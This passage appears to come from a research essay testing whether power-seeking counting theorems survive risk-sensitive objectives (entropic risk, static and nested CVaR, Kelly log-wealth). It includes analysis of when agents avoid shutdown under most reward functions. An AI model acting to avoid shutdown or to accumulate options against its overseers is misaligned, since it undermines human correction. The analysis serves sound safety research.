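Treating each trajectory as a final outcome does not solve the problem, because most permutations of trajectories do not correspond to any reward function over states. Suppose an agent visits H or T at each of two steps, H has reward 1, T has reward 0, and the steps have weights 0.9 and 0.81. The four trajectories have returns of 1.71, 0.9, 0.81 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these returns to the trajectories, but only two of them can come from rewards on H and T, so a result that holds for most of the 24 may not hold for those two. The permutations must therefore act on states, and B must contain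 copies of A's trajectory distributions, which is the stronger condition from the general proof.

In the seven-state environment, copies of visit distributions are again not enough. *Left* tosses a coin at every step, while each action on the right tosses only once. Suppose one state on each side has reward 1 and γ = 0.9. Both sides have an expected return of 4.5, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. An entropic agent prefers the repeated tosses at every positive β. With β = 1, the scores are 3.98 on the left and 0.69 on the right, and with β = 0.01 they are 4.49 and 4.40.

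The eight ties in the earlier risk-neutral count are all of this kind. The entropic agent prefers left in each of them, so a 10 to 3 majority for right becomes an 11 to 10 majority for left. The majority theorem for visit distributions is therefore false for entropic agents, even very slightly risk-averse ones.

If β is small, though, risk aversion can change the agent's preference between A and B only when their best expected returns are tied or nearly tied. The entropic score is never more than βΔ²/8 below the mean, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. This is a standard bound that Hau and colleagues use in their proofs. If the best expected returns in A and B differ by more than βΔ²/8, the entropic agent therefore has the same preference as the risk-neutral one. In an orbit with no ties, the original count is unchanged for all sufficiently small β,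 even without the stronger condition.

### Why the best policy depends on the date

Planners usually solve MDPs by dynamic programming, which works backward from later decisions to earlier ones. Under most risk measures this is difficult, because the best decision may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Under exponential utility it does not. If an agent has collected c by step t, and Y is its return from then on, discounted back to step t, then

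exp(−β(c + γ^t·Y)) = exp(−βc) · exp(−(βγ^t)·Y).

The agent can no longer affect the first factor, so it ranks its remaining options as a new agent would, but with βγ^t in place of β. Economists call this indifference to past gains constant absolute risk aversion (CARA).

Hau and colleagues build their planning method on this change in β. The value of state s at step t is

v_t(s) = max over actions a of ERM[r(s, a) + γ·v_{t+1}(S′)], calculated with risk level βγ^t,

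where ERM is the entropic score, r(s, a) is the reward for action a and S′ is the next state. The method also requires that an agent facing a gamble over gambles can replace each inner gamble with its score without changing the total. Among law-invariant measures, only entropic risk has this property, if one counts its two limits, the mean and the worst case.

Because the effective β shrinks, an agent may avoid a gamble today and accept the same gamble later. Suppose that at every step an agent chooses between moving to M, with reward 4, and tossing a fair coin between G, with reward 10, and Z, with reward 0. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the effective β is 0.086 at step 8, where the toss is worth 3.96, and 0.077 at step 9, where it is worth 4.06. The best plan is to choose M through step 8 and toss the coin from step 9 on.

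*A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* showed in 1976 that the best policy under exponential utility may not be stationary. Hau and colleagues prove that, to act optimally, an agent needs to know only the current state and time step, and never needs to randomise. They also show that switching to the risk-neutral policy after T steps lowers the agent's score by at most βγ^(2T)Δ²/8. In the coin example, where Δ is at most 100 and the total score is above 36, switching after 40 steps lowers the score by no more than about 0.05.

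Adjusting β matters in practice too. Hau and colleagues tested their method on five standard problems, using a related measure of bad outcomes called entropic value at risk. A version that kept β constant over time did worse on all five. In a problem about swimming up a river, it scored 217, compared with 303 for the version that adjusted β.

Because β shrinks over time, the sets A and B in the counting argument must include policies that change with the date, but they need not include policies that respond to past rewards. Delay also makes extra options more attractive relative to safe ones. With the earlier outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 6, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, B wins by 14 to 10 if the outcomes arrive immediately. If they arrive ten steps later, the effective β is 0.35 and B wins by 16 to 8. After twenty steps it is 0.12, and B wins by 18 to 6, the same split as for a risk-neutral agent.

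### Long-run averages

Turner and colleagues' results on shutdown concern average reward per step. The entropic counterpart scores the total reward over n steps, divides by n, and lets n grow without limit:

J = lim −(1/(βn)) · ln E[exp(−β · total reward over n steps)].

There is no discounting, so β stays constant. *An Optimality System for Finite Average Markov Decision Chains Under Risk-Aversion* (Alanís-Durán and Cavazos-Cadena, 2012) proves that every finite MDP has a stationary policy that is optimal for this criterion.

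The difficulty is that J depends on more than how often the agent visits each state. In the following four processes, a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0 each take up half the time in expectation:

| Process | Entropic score per step, β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 0.50 |
| A fair coin toss at every step | 0.38 |
| A 10% chance of switching at each step | 0.10 |
| One fair coin toss, then the same state forever | 0 |

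Averaging over many steps does not remove the penalty for risk, because the agent adjusts the total for risk before dividing by the number of steps, n. With independent tosses, the variance of the total grows in proportion to n, so the penalty per step stays about the same. The risk-adjusted value per toss is exactly −ln((1 + e^(−1))/2), or about 0.38. When switching is rare, good and bad periods last longer, which makes the total even more variable.

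In the last process, the total is either n or 0, so E[exp(−total)] = ½ + ½e^(−n). As n grows, this approaches ½, so its logarithm divided by n approaches 0. The limit would be the same if the chance of the bad state were one in a million. When chance decides which permanent class of states an agent enters, the agent's long-run score is that of the worst class with any positive probability.

Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández (2005) prove a general equation of this kind in *A Characterization of the Optimal Risk-Sensitive Average Cost*. In terms of rewards instead of costs, the value of an action is the value of the worst state it might lead to next, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. They assume that under every policy the agent reaches one particular state within a bounded expected time, which rules out separate permanent classes. Alanís-Durán and Cavazos-Cadena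 remove this assumption by dividing the states into groups, each with its own long-run value.

Even states that the agent eventually leaves for good can affect the score. In a version of an example by Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández, an agent starts in a state that it leaves with probability 0.1 at each step. It receives −1 per step while it is there and 0 per step forever after, so its long-run average reward is 0. The probability that it is still in the bad state after n steps is 0.9^n, but at β = 1 the exponential gives that event a weight of e^n, which grows faster than the probability shrinks. The entropic score is therefore −1 − ln 0.9, or about −0.89 per step. If β is below about 0.105, the score is 0.

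Theorem 6.13 takes none of this into account, because it compares only recurrent state distributions. Turner and colleagues already warn that irregular randomness makes its conditions hard to meet. In the seven-state environment the conditions do hold, since the distributions on the right contain two copies of the one on the left. A hand count nevertheless gives the entropic agent the opposite majority:

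| Objective | Right better | Left better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, or expected discounted return | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Entropic risk of discounted return, any β above 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Long-run entropic risk, any β above 0 | 2 | 11 | 8 |

The last row matches the CVaR count for the same environment, and for the same reason.

The corollary about shutdown is more robust. Suppose the agent can reach two states, x and y, within a fixed number of steps and stay in either forever. If ending up in x is strictly better than every alternative, x must have a higher reward than y. Swapping their rewards makes y better than x, so x is no longer the best place to end up. The swap turns different reward functions into different reward functions, so ending up somewhere other than x is at least as likely to be best as ending up in x. If x is shutdown and y is a safe permanent alternative,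 a long-run entropic agent therefore avoids shutdown under most reward functions.

The result can fail completely when there is no safe alternative. Suppose the ghosts in Pac-Man move at random, every strategy has some chance of eventually getting the player caught, and all deaths lead to the same "game over" state. Then no strategy's long-run score can exceed the reward of that state, which the player can get by dying immediately. Trying to survive is therefore never strictly better than dying immediately, whatever the reward function, and it is strictly worse for some reward functions.

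This is partly an artefact of dividing by an unlimited number of steps. Suppose being alive is worth 1 per step, being dead is worth 0, and the player faces a single one-in-a-million risk of death at the start. With β = 1, the score of the undivided total approaches −ln(0.000001) ≈ 13.8, well above the 0 from dying at once. The score per step falls to 0 because this bounded total is divided by an ever-larger number of steps. An agent that maximises the entropic risk of its discounted return would still choose to live.

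### How behaviour changes as β rises

In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) study all values of β together, for undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps. They prove that the best policy changes at only finitely many values of β, which they call breakpoints, and stays the same between them. If rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random, with probability 1 each breakpoint changes the action in just one state at one time step. They call the full set of best policies the optimality front.

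An orbit contains finitely many reward functions, each with finitely many breakpoints, so the count over an orbit also changes in steps. In the four-outcome example, 0.24 and 0.66 are such breakpoints. There may be few breakpoints in practice. When Marthe and colleagues generated random one-step problems and increased the number of actions from 5 to 50, the average number of breakpoints rose only from 1.25 to 2.36.

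Longer problems have more policies on the optimality front. One of their test environments is a shop that can hold 10 items and decides how many to order in each of 10 periods, with random demand averaging 5 items. Its front contained 20 policies. The risk-neutral policy had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of earning no more than a quarter of the best expected profit. The most suitable policy on the front reduced this to about 1 in 79,000.

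Their other environment is a grid with a cliff along one edge. The agent has 15 steps to reach a goal, and its moves sometimes go in a random direction. Falling gives a return of −0.5, reaching the goal gives between 0.5 and 1 depending on speed, and doing neither gives 0. Marthe and colleagues write β with the opposite sign, but here positive β means aversion to risk. At β = −10, a strong taste for risk, the agent walks along the edge. At β = 5, it takes the long way round. At β = 10, it keeps away from the cliff and does not try to reach the goal.

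The exponential utility explains why. For a goal worth 0.6 at β = 10, falling is worse than finishing with nothing by e^5 − 1 ≈ 147 units of utility, while reaching the goal is better than nothing by only about 1. An additional 0.7% chance of falling is therefore enough to outweigh certain success. At β = 5, it takes an additional chance of about 8.5%.

The cliff experiment shows that an entropic agent can give up a valuable outcome because the route to it is dangerous. It uses only one reward function, so it does not test whether most reward functions favour having more options. That test would include many reward functions that place rewards elsewhere on the grid, some on squares the agent can reach safely.

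All these results concern agents that find the best policy, but training with an entropic objective may not produce such an agent. In a simple example, Nass and colleagues found that risk-averse updates always reduced random exploration, whereas risk-seeking updates could increase it. They warn that a risk-averse learner may settle on a policy too early. Like DQN in *Montezuma's Revenge*, such a learner might fail to pursue distant options that a risk-averse planner would choose.

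## CVaR: when an agent may prefer fewer options

An agent that maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α looks only at the worst α share of its possible returns. A second formula for the same quantity shows how such an agent plans. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, use it as their definition:

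CVaR_α(X) = max over z of ( z − (1/α) · E[max(z − X, 0)] ).

Here X is the return, z is a target the agent chooses, and max(z − X, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below the target. Suppose the return is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise. At the 50% level, the best target is 1, the expected shortfall is 1/4, and the score is 1 − 2 · 1/4 = 0.5. Averaging the worst half of cases directly gives the same result, because half of those returns are 0 and half are 1.

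For a fixed target, minimising the expected shortfall is an ordinary expected-utility problem. But the best target depends on the available options, so the agent in effect changes its utility function when its options change, and no single utility function reproduces CVaR.

### Why past rewards matter

Suppose a fair coin toss sends an agent through a state with reward 0 or a state with reward 2. Both lead to state C, where the agent chooses between a sure 1 and a fair coin toss for 0 or 3. Rewards are not discounted, and the CVaR level is 50%. Each plan has four equally likely totals:

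| Plan in state C | Totals | CVaR, worst 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 1 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1 |
| Always toss | 0, 3, 2, 5 | 1 |
| Toss only after a reward of 2 | 1, 1, 2, 5 | 1 |
| Toss only after a reward of 0 | 0, 3, 3, 3 | 1.5 |

The best plan has a target of 3. An agent that has collected 0 still needs 3, and the toss has a smaller expected shortfall (1.5) than the sure option (2). An agent that has collected 2 needs only 1 more, which the sure option provides. A stationary policy must act the same way in C every time, so it scores 1, and choosing at random in C does not raise that score.

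*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves that for CVaR, and for any other weighted average of the return's quantiles, some best plan depends only on the current state, the time step and the total reward so far. Rounding each reward up to a multiple of a small number η makes planning easier and lowers the final score by at most η.

With discounting, the agent does not even need to track the date. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds to the state a running quantity called stock. For CVaR, the stock can start at −z. After each step the agent adds the new reward and divides by the discount factor γ, so the stock always shows how far the agent is from its target, measured in current rewards. Dividing by γ rescales every possible shortfall equally, so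 it does not change which action is best. A stationary policy over state and stock is therefore enough.

Turner and colleagues define visit distributions only for policies that are stationary in the original states, which excludes the best plan in the example. If the agent could take a sure 1.25 instead of going to C, the sure 1.25 would be the best option among stationary policies, although going to C is worth 1.5 with the best plan.

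The comparison has to use complete plans. Treating each pair of state and stock as a new state would not fix the theorem. The stock depends on the rewards, so permuting the rewards also changes how the stock moves.

### When the agent can commit to a plan

Let A be the set of all plans that begin with action a, and B the set of all plans that begin with action b. Plans may use the whole past. B contains a copy of A if there is a relabelling of states φ, its own inverse, with these properties:

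- It leaves the starting state where it is, and it turns the next-state probabilities of a into those of b.
- For every state s that the agent might reach after a, and every action there, the state φ(s) has an action whose next-state probabilities are the relabelled ones.

Every plan in A then has a counterpart in B. On each relabelled history, the counterpart takes the action that matches the original plan's. Under the relabelled reward function, it receives the same reward at every step. Its running total is therefore also the same, so even plans that depend on past rewards have counterparts.

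The general proof for law-invariant measures, adapted from Turner and Tadepalli, now applies at every level α and gives the same factor of n when B contains n copies of A. It still applies only if the agent chooses a complete plan at the start and carries it out.

### When the agent cannot commit

Suppose an agent with a CVaR level of 50% faces a 1/4 chance of receiving 0. Otherwise, it arrives at a state where it can choose between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 0.7 with probability 1/3 and 2.2 with probability 2/3. It can evaluate the choice before it knows whether it will arrive, or afterwards:

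| Option on arrival | CVaR in advance | CVaR on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.35 | 1.2 |

In advance, the worst half of cases consists of the 1/4 chance of getting 0 and the worst results on arrival, which make up another 1/4. If the agent plans to gamble, those results on arrival are all 0.7, so the average over the worst half is 0.35. On arrival, the agent can no longer get 0. The worst half of the remaining cases includes some in which the gamble pays 2.2, which raises the average to 1.2.

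The agent therefore plans to take the sure 1 and then changes its mind. If it foresees this, it values the whole situation at only 0.35. Without the gamble, it would value the situation at 0.5, so it would give up to 0.15 to have the gamble removed.

Economists call this kind of reversal time inconsistency. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in the other direction. An agent with a CVaR level of 10% has a 90% chance of receiving 2 and a 10% chance of reaching a state where it must choose again. The safe option there gives 0 for certain, and the risky one gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. In advance, a plan to take the risky option scores 0.7 and a plan to take the safe one scores 0. On arrival, the scores are −2 and 0, so the agent takes the safe option. In advance, it would therefore give up as much as 0.7 to have the safe option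 removed.

The proof fails at its second step, the claim that adding lotteries to a set never lowers its best score. This holds for the best plan in the set, but an agent that cannot commit has to score the set by the plan it will actually follow. Adding the gamble lowers that score from 0.5 to 0.35. The first step still holds, because relabelling changes nothing. The third step also fails, because B can now be worth less than the copy of A inside it.

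The failed proof leaves open whether the majority claim is false, but counting over an orbit shows that it is. This example again uses a level of 50%. An agent chooses between two doors, A and B. Behind either door, it has a 40% chance in total of ending in one of three equally likely dead ends, which are the same for both doors. If it avoids them, door A gives it outcome P, while door B lets it choose between outcome Q and a gamble that gives G1 with probability 0.6 and G2 or G3 with probability 0.2 each. Swapping P and Q turns A's only plan into one of B's, so B contains a copy of A.

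One of these eight outcomes has a return of 10, another has a return of 1, and the rest have 0. A hand count over the 56 possible arrangements gives these totals:

| Agent | B better | A better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected return | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| Maximises CVaR and can commit | 13 | 13 | 30 |
| Maximises CVaR, cannot commit and foresees this | 12 | 13 | 31 |

Most of the change comes from CVaR itself. The gamble always leaves at least a 50% overall chance of a zero return, so it scores 0 when evaluated in advance, and B's 4:1 advantage becomes an even split. The agent's inability to commit then changes one arrangement, where Q returns 1 and G1 returns 10. The agent takes the gamble on arrival because it scores 2 at that point, although the same plan scores 0 in advance.

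That one arrangement reverses the majority. Adding more gambles of the same kind behind door B makes the reversal larger. With ten of them, A is better in 67 arrangements and B in 57, even though B has eleven options and A has one.

All of this assumes that the agent predicts its own behaviour correctly. An agent that wrongly expects to follow its plan chooses its first action exactly as a committed agent would, so the majority result still holds for that action. The agent may then abandon the plan that made the action attractive.

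### What commitment requires

To keep to its plan, a CVaR maximiser has to change how cautious it is as events unfold. In the example with the sure 1, the advance calculation counts only the worst third of results after arrival, so the agent must act at a CVaR level of 1/3 once it arrives. At that level the gamble scores 0.7, less than the sure 1. The agent has to become more cautious after good luck and bolder after bad luck, as in Gagne and Dayan's example of bad luck, where the level rises from 10% to 100%.

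Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) built a planning method on this idea in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. It adds the current risk level, instead of past reward, to the state. They claimed the method finds the best plan for every starting level at once, and many later papers adopted it.

Hau and colleagues found a counterexample with only one decision. The CVaR level is 50%, and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one state it receives 10. In the other it can take 0, or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. Planning to gamble scores −14 and planning to take 0 scores 0. The best possible score is therefore 0, but the risk-level method calculates it as 4.

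The error arises because the method reverses the order of two steps. CVaR is the lowest average obtainable by shifting probability toward bad cases, within limits set by α. A real agent must choose its action before the worst shift for that action is calculated, but the method in effect lets it choose a different action for each shift. Methods that track accumulated reward do not have this problem.

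Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, construct an MDP in which different starting risk levels require incompatible actions at the same state and current risk level. No single policy based only on the state and current risk level is best for every starting level, and better algorithms cannot fully solve this problem. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each starting level of interest.

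### Nested CVaR

Another way to avoid changes of mind is to build them into the objective. The CVaR discussed so far applies once to the total return, and researchers call it static. Nested CVaR applies the same level afresh at every step, working backward from the end:

CVaR_α[ R₀ + γ · CVaR_α[ R₁ + γ · CVaR_α[ R₂ + … ] ] ],

where each inner score depends on the state the agent has reached by then. In the example with the sure 1, the agent values arrival at 1.2 because it will take the gamble. Its score in advance is the average of 0 and 1.2, which is 0.6. Planning to take the sure 1 scores 0.5, so the agent prefers the gamble both before and after it arrives.

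Nested CVaR restores the step of the proof that failed. The value of a state is the score of the best action there, so an extra action can never lower it. Raising the value of one state also never lowers the value of the states before it. Relabelling leaves every score unchanged, since the calculation uses only rewards and next-state probabilities. The majority result therefore holds for nested CVaR, without requiring commitment, whenever B contains step-by-step copies of A.

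Nested CVaR may make an agent extremely cautious. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes a series of favourable bets, each of which wins 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 otherwise. At a level of 10%, one bet scores −1 under either kind of CVaR. Four bets in a row score about +0.88 under static CVaR, because four losses are very unlikely. Under nested CVaR they score −4, as if the agent were certain to lose every time.

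In Gagne and Dayan's modified version of their two-stage problem, a nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a chance of losing 5 that is only one in a thousand, even from the intermediate state. A static CVaR maximiser takes the risky route, which also offers a 90% chance of winning 2.

But nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. Gagne and Dayan also describe an agent that receives a reward of 1 only if it survives a series of steps, each with a 5% risk of death. At a CVaR level of 10%, the nested calculation multiplies the risk of death at each step by ten, from 5% to 50%. Three steps from the reward, the nested score is 0.5³ = 0.125. The static score is 0 because the overall chance of dying is about 14%, so the agent dies in all of the worst 10% of cases.

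A result by Chow and colleagues helps to explain both examples. They prove that static CVaR equals the expected return under the worst distortion of the transition probabilities, where the distortions along any trajectory can multiply its probability by at most 1/α. Making an early loss more likely uses up this limit, so static CVaR cannot treat every bet as a loss. Good luck early on leaves room for more distortion at later steps. Nested CVaR applies a separate limit of 1/α at each step, so it can treat repeated bets as losses, but it cannot carry unused distortion over to later steps.

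The two objectives also give very different counts in the seven-state environment, where *left* tosses a coin at every step and each action on the right tosses only once. With two rewarded states, γ = 0.9 and a level of 50%, the totals are:

| Objective | Right better | Left better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | 2 | 11 | 8 |
| Nested CVaR | 2 | 1 | 18 |

Under nested CVaR, the agent values every toss by its worse result, so *left* gains nothing from averaging over repeated tosses, and a side is worth something only if both states in a pair have rewards. The right has two such pairs and the left has one. More cases again favor *right* than *left*, but the agent is now indifferent in 18 of 21.

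### What cautious agents did in simulations

Chow and colleagues tested their method on a grid with 3,312 open squares and 80 obstacles. An agent had to reach a fixed destination, with a penalty of 1 per move and a 5% chance that each move went in a random direction. Hitting an obstacle added a penalty of 40 and ended the run. They planned one route to minimize the expected total penalty and another to minimize its CVaR at a level of 11%, then ran each 400 times on maps where many of the obstacles had shifted by a square.

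| | Failed runs out of 400 | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | over 120 | 18.137 |
| CVaR, worst 11% | 5 | 18.878 |

The cautious agent avoided nearly all crashes, at about 4% higher cost. The later counterexample means its route may not have been the best available, but the failure counts still hold because they record what happened in simulation.

These results are evidence that the cautious agent avoided hazards, not that it preferred to have more options. A crash ends the run, so by crashing less the agent did keep its options open more often. But it had a reason to avoid crashes because this particular cost function penalized them heavily. If the obstacles had carried large rewards, the same caution could have led the agent toward them. Chow and colleagues measured costs and crashes, but did not vary the goal or count how many squares the agent could still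 reach.

In Gagne and Dayan's grid, caution could mean giving up. The agent starts in the top left corner. Leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left costs 2, and falling off the bottom costs 15. Either move may push the agent downward by accident, and moving right is twice as likely to do so as moving left. At a level of 18%, the three ways of applying CVaR produce different behaviour:

- A static CVaR maximiser that keeps to its plan heads for the goal from every square, even in the bottom row.
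- An agent that applies static CVaR afresh in each square sets out for the goal, but turns back if it slips into a lower row.
- A nested CVaR maximiser leaves on the left immediately.

The nested agent takes a sure loss and ends the episode, although staying would have kept all three endings possible. At much higher or lower CVaR levels, the differences mostly disappear, and all three agents either pursue the goal or quit at once. Gagne and Dayan calculated the committed policy with Chow and colleagues' method, so that policy may also fall short of the true optimum.

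Their other grid has a lava pit along the bottom row, between the start and the goal. The nested agent goes straight up to the top row before crossing, far from the pit. The committed agent passes closer to the pit at first and keeps further away near the end, because surviving the early danger makes it more cautious. Both agents head for the same goal, but their routes differ in how far they stay from the pit.

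More recent work has focused on training agents to use accumulated reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues added stock to DQN, a learning algorithm, and tested it in small grids and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores when they changed its starting stock. A learned policy can therefore respond to past reward as a committed CVaR plan requires, but the Pong experiment used target scores and did not measure whether the agent kept more options open.

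## Log wealth: one fixed goal, and a gain from having more bets

CVaR and entropic risk are attitudes to risk that an agent can combine with any goal. A log-wealth objective also fixes the goal. More money is always better, and each doubling of wealth is worth the same. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) arrives at this objective by imagining a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet on them at even money.

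### Growth in repeated bets

Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time and the gambler stakes a fraction f of his wealth in every round. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After N rounds with W wins and L losses, the logarithm of his wealth has grown per round by

(W/N) · ln(1 + f) + (L/N) · ln(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, W/N approaches 0.6 and L/N approaches 0.4, so long-run growth is

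g(f) = 0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in log wealth in a single round, so maximising expected log wealth maximises long-run growth. Growth is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. The gambler should therefore stake 20% of his wealth each round, a rule now called the Kelly criterion. His growth is then about 0.0201 per round. Kelly proved that the best growth rate at even money equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, here 0.029 bits per tip.

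The next table compares stakes for a gambler who starts with 100 and plays 100 rounds.

| Stake | Growth per round | Median final wealth | Expected final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | 450 | 724 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | 749 | 5,050 |
| 30% | 0.0147 | 437 | 33,900 |
| 40% | −0.0024 | 78 | 220,000 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0 | 8.3 billion |

Expected wealth rises with the stake, so an agent that maximises it stakes everything every round. It keeps its money only if it wins all 100 rounds, which has a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. If it plays forever, it goes broke with probability 1. Staking more than about 38.9% of wealth each round also shrinks it toward zero in the long run, even though every bet is favourable.

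Kelly compared only gamblers who always stake the same fraction of their wealth. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the result to strategies that change with past outcomes. He proved that no strategy can outgrow the log-wealth strategy indefinitely, and that any strategy that does not come close to it in the long run falls behind without limit. He also proved that, under a mild technical condition, the log-wealth strategy's expected time to reach a wealth target exceeds that of any rival by at most a constant, however large the target.

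These results depend on reinvestment. Kelly's counterexample is a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His gains add up instead of multiplying, so he should maximise his expected gain each week.

They also depend on knowing the odds. If the true chance of winning is 55% but the gambler believes it is 60%, his 20% stake gives growth of about −0.0001, while a 10% stake would give 0.0050. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-horizon decision-making, describes how the professional bettor Bill Benter staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount to guard against such errors.

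### Why a counting theorem says little here

Using a logarithm does not by itself invalidate the counting argument. If an agent maximises the expected logarithm of the positive return that a reward function assigns to each outcome, its score depends only on the distribution of the return, so the general proof for law-invariant measures covers it.

Most permutations of log wealth no longer increase with wealth, which is the same obstacle that limited Tarsney's result on random utility functions. If action A leads to a wealth of 100 and action B lets the agent choose between 1 and 10, B is the better choice under four of the six permutations, but the log-wealth agent takes A.

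Restricting the count to agents that prefer more money does not help. Turner and Tadepalli allow the set of permitted parameters to be smaller than a full orbit, but their proof requires the permuted parameters to stay in that set. No permutation can redirect a log-wealth agent without taking it outside the set, so the theorem's condition holds only if the agent never strictly preferred A.

How strongly a log-wealth agent is drawn to extra options therefore has to come from a direct calculation.

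### A second bet

Suppose the agent can place a second bet in every round, also at even money and with a 60% chance of winning, and that the two results are independent. If it stakes f on each, its wealth is multiplied by 1 + 2f with probability 0.36 and by 1 − 2f with probability 0.16, and stays the same otherwise. Growth is

g₂(f) = 0.36 · ln(1 + 2f) + 0.16 · ln(1 − 2f),

which is highest when 2f = 5/13, or about 19.2% on each bet. Unequal stakes cannot do better, because the two bets are interchangeable and the problem is concave. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) shows that Kelly problems with many bets per round always have this convenient form.

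The second bet raises growth from 0.0201 to 0.0395 per round. To find what it is worth, suppose the agent gives up a share c of its starting wealth for 100 rounds of access. It breaks even when

ln(1 − c) + 100 · 0.03947 = 100 · 0.02014,

so 1 − c = exp(−1.933) ≈ 0.145. The agent would give up about 86% of its wealth.

An agent that maximises expected wealth would pay nothing for a second bet. It already stakes everything on the first, which multiplies its expected wealth by 1.2. If it cannot borrow, splitting its money between two bets with the same average return gives the same expected wealth.

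The second bet helps the log-wealth agent only because holding both bets creates a new gamble with a better spread of results. If the agent could place only one bet in each round, or if both depended on the same coin toss, its growth would stay at 0.0201. In the counting theorems, by contrast, an extra copy of an option adds to the majority even though the agent can choose only one.

Each further independent bet adds slightly less than the one before. The second raises growth by 0.0193, and the third raises it by 0.0185, to about 0.0580. Growth cannot exceed ln 1.2 ≈ 0.182 however many such bets there are, because expected wealth grows by at most 20% per round and the expected logarithm is never above the logarithm of the expectation.

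Kelly noted that his gambler sometimes bets on events where the expected gain is negative. For example, in a race with three runners, the first wins with probability 0.6 and pays 2 for every 1 staked, the second wins with probability 0.3 and pays 3, and the third wins with probability 0.1 and pays 5. A bet on the second runner returns only 0.9 on average. If the agent can bet only on the first, it stakes 20% of its wealth and its growth is 0.0201, as before. If it can also bet on the second, Kelly's formula stakes 30% on the first and 10% on the second, and growth rises to 0.0267. The agent can stake more on the first runner because the second bet may pay out when the first loses. To have the second bet available for 100 rounds, the agent would give up about 48% of its wealth, although an expected-wealth maximiser would never place that bet.

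### Why being richer does not change the bets

All these bets scale with wealth. If the agent has wealth w and a bet changes its money by a fraction x of the stake, then

ln(w · (1 + f·x)) = ln w + ln(1 + f·x).

The first term does not depend on f, so w does not affect the best stake. An agent with 10 and an agent with 10 million both stake 20% on the single bet, and both would give up 86% of their wealth for 100 rounds with the second bet available.

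A log-wealth agent still wants money. Doubling its starting wealth raises its expected log wealth by ln 2 ≈ 0.693, as much as having the second bet for about 36 rounds. But more money doesn't give it more choices in this setting, because every bet is already available at every level of wealth. The usual argument that resources are useful for almost any goal relies partly on resources widening the set of possible actions, so that part of the argument doesn't apply here.

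However, a richer log-wealth agent values bets of a fixed size more, as it did the earlier 5% chance of 1,000. A minimum stake has a similar effect, because wealth then gives access to options. If the smallest allowed bet is 10, an agent with 50 can make its ideal 20% bet, but an agent with 20 would have to risk half its money, which lowers its expected log wealth by 0.034 in that round.

### Is growth the right goal?

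In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), the economist Paul Samuelson agreed that the growth strategy is virtually certain to end ahead over many rounds. But he denied that this makes it the best strategy for an agent whose utility is something other than log wealth, such as the square root of wealth. For such an agent, the growth strategy is suboptimal at every horizon and never becomes a good approximation of the best strategy.

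In the 60% bet, an agent that maximises the expected square root of its wealth stakes 38.5% per round. Its growth is only 0.001 per round, so it almost certainly falls behind the Kelly gambler. Yet its expected square root of wealth is 60% higher than the Kelly strategy would give after 100 rounds, and more than 100 times higher after 1,000. Rare runs with many wins account for the difference.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) generalises this point. Over long horizons, an agent whose utility is a power of wealth bets like a Kelly gambler with distorted beliefs. The square-root agent stakes what a Kelly gambler would stake on a bet won 69% of the time. An agent more cautious than the log agent bets as if wins were rarer than they are. Log utility divides the two cases, and there the typical share of wins determines the choice.

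The value of the second bet also depends on the utility function. The next table gives the sure growth rate that each agent would consider as good as its bets, and the share of its wealth it would give up for 100 rounds of access to the second bet.

| Utility of wealth w | Stake with one bet | Equivalent growth, one bet | Equivalent growth, two bets | Wealth given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 100% | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0% |
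| √w | 38.5% | 0.039 | 0.073 | 97% |
| ln w | 20% | 0.020 | 0.039 | 86% |
| −1/w | 10.1% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 63% |

The value of the extra bet first rises and then falls as risk aversion increases. The risk-neutral agent is indifferent to it, the mildly averse agent values it most, and more cautious agents value it less because they stake so little on either bet.

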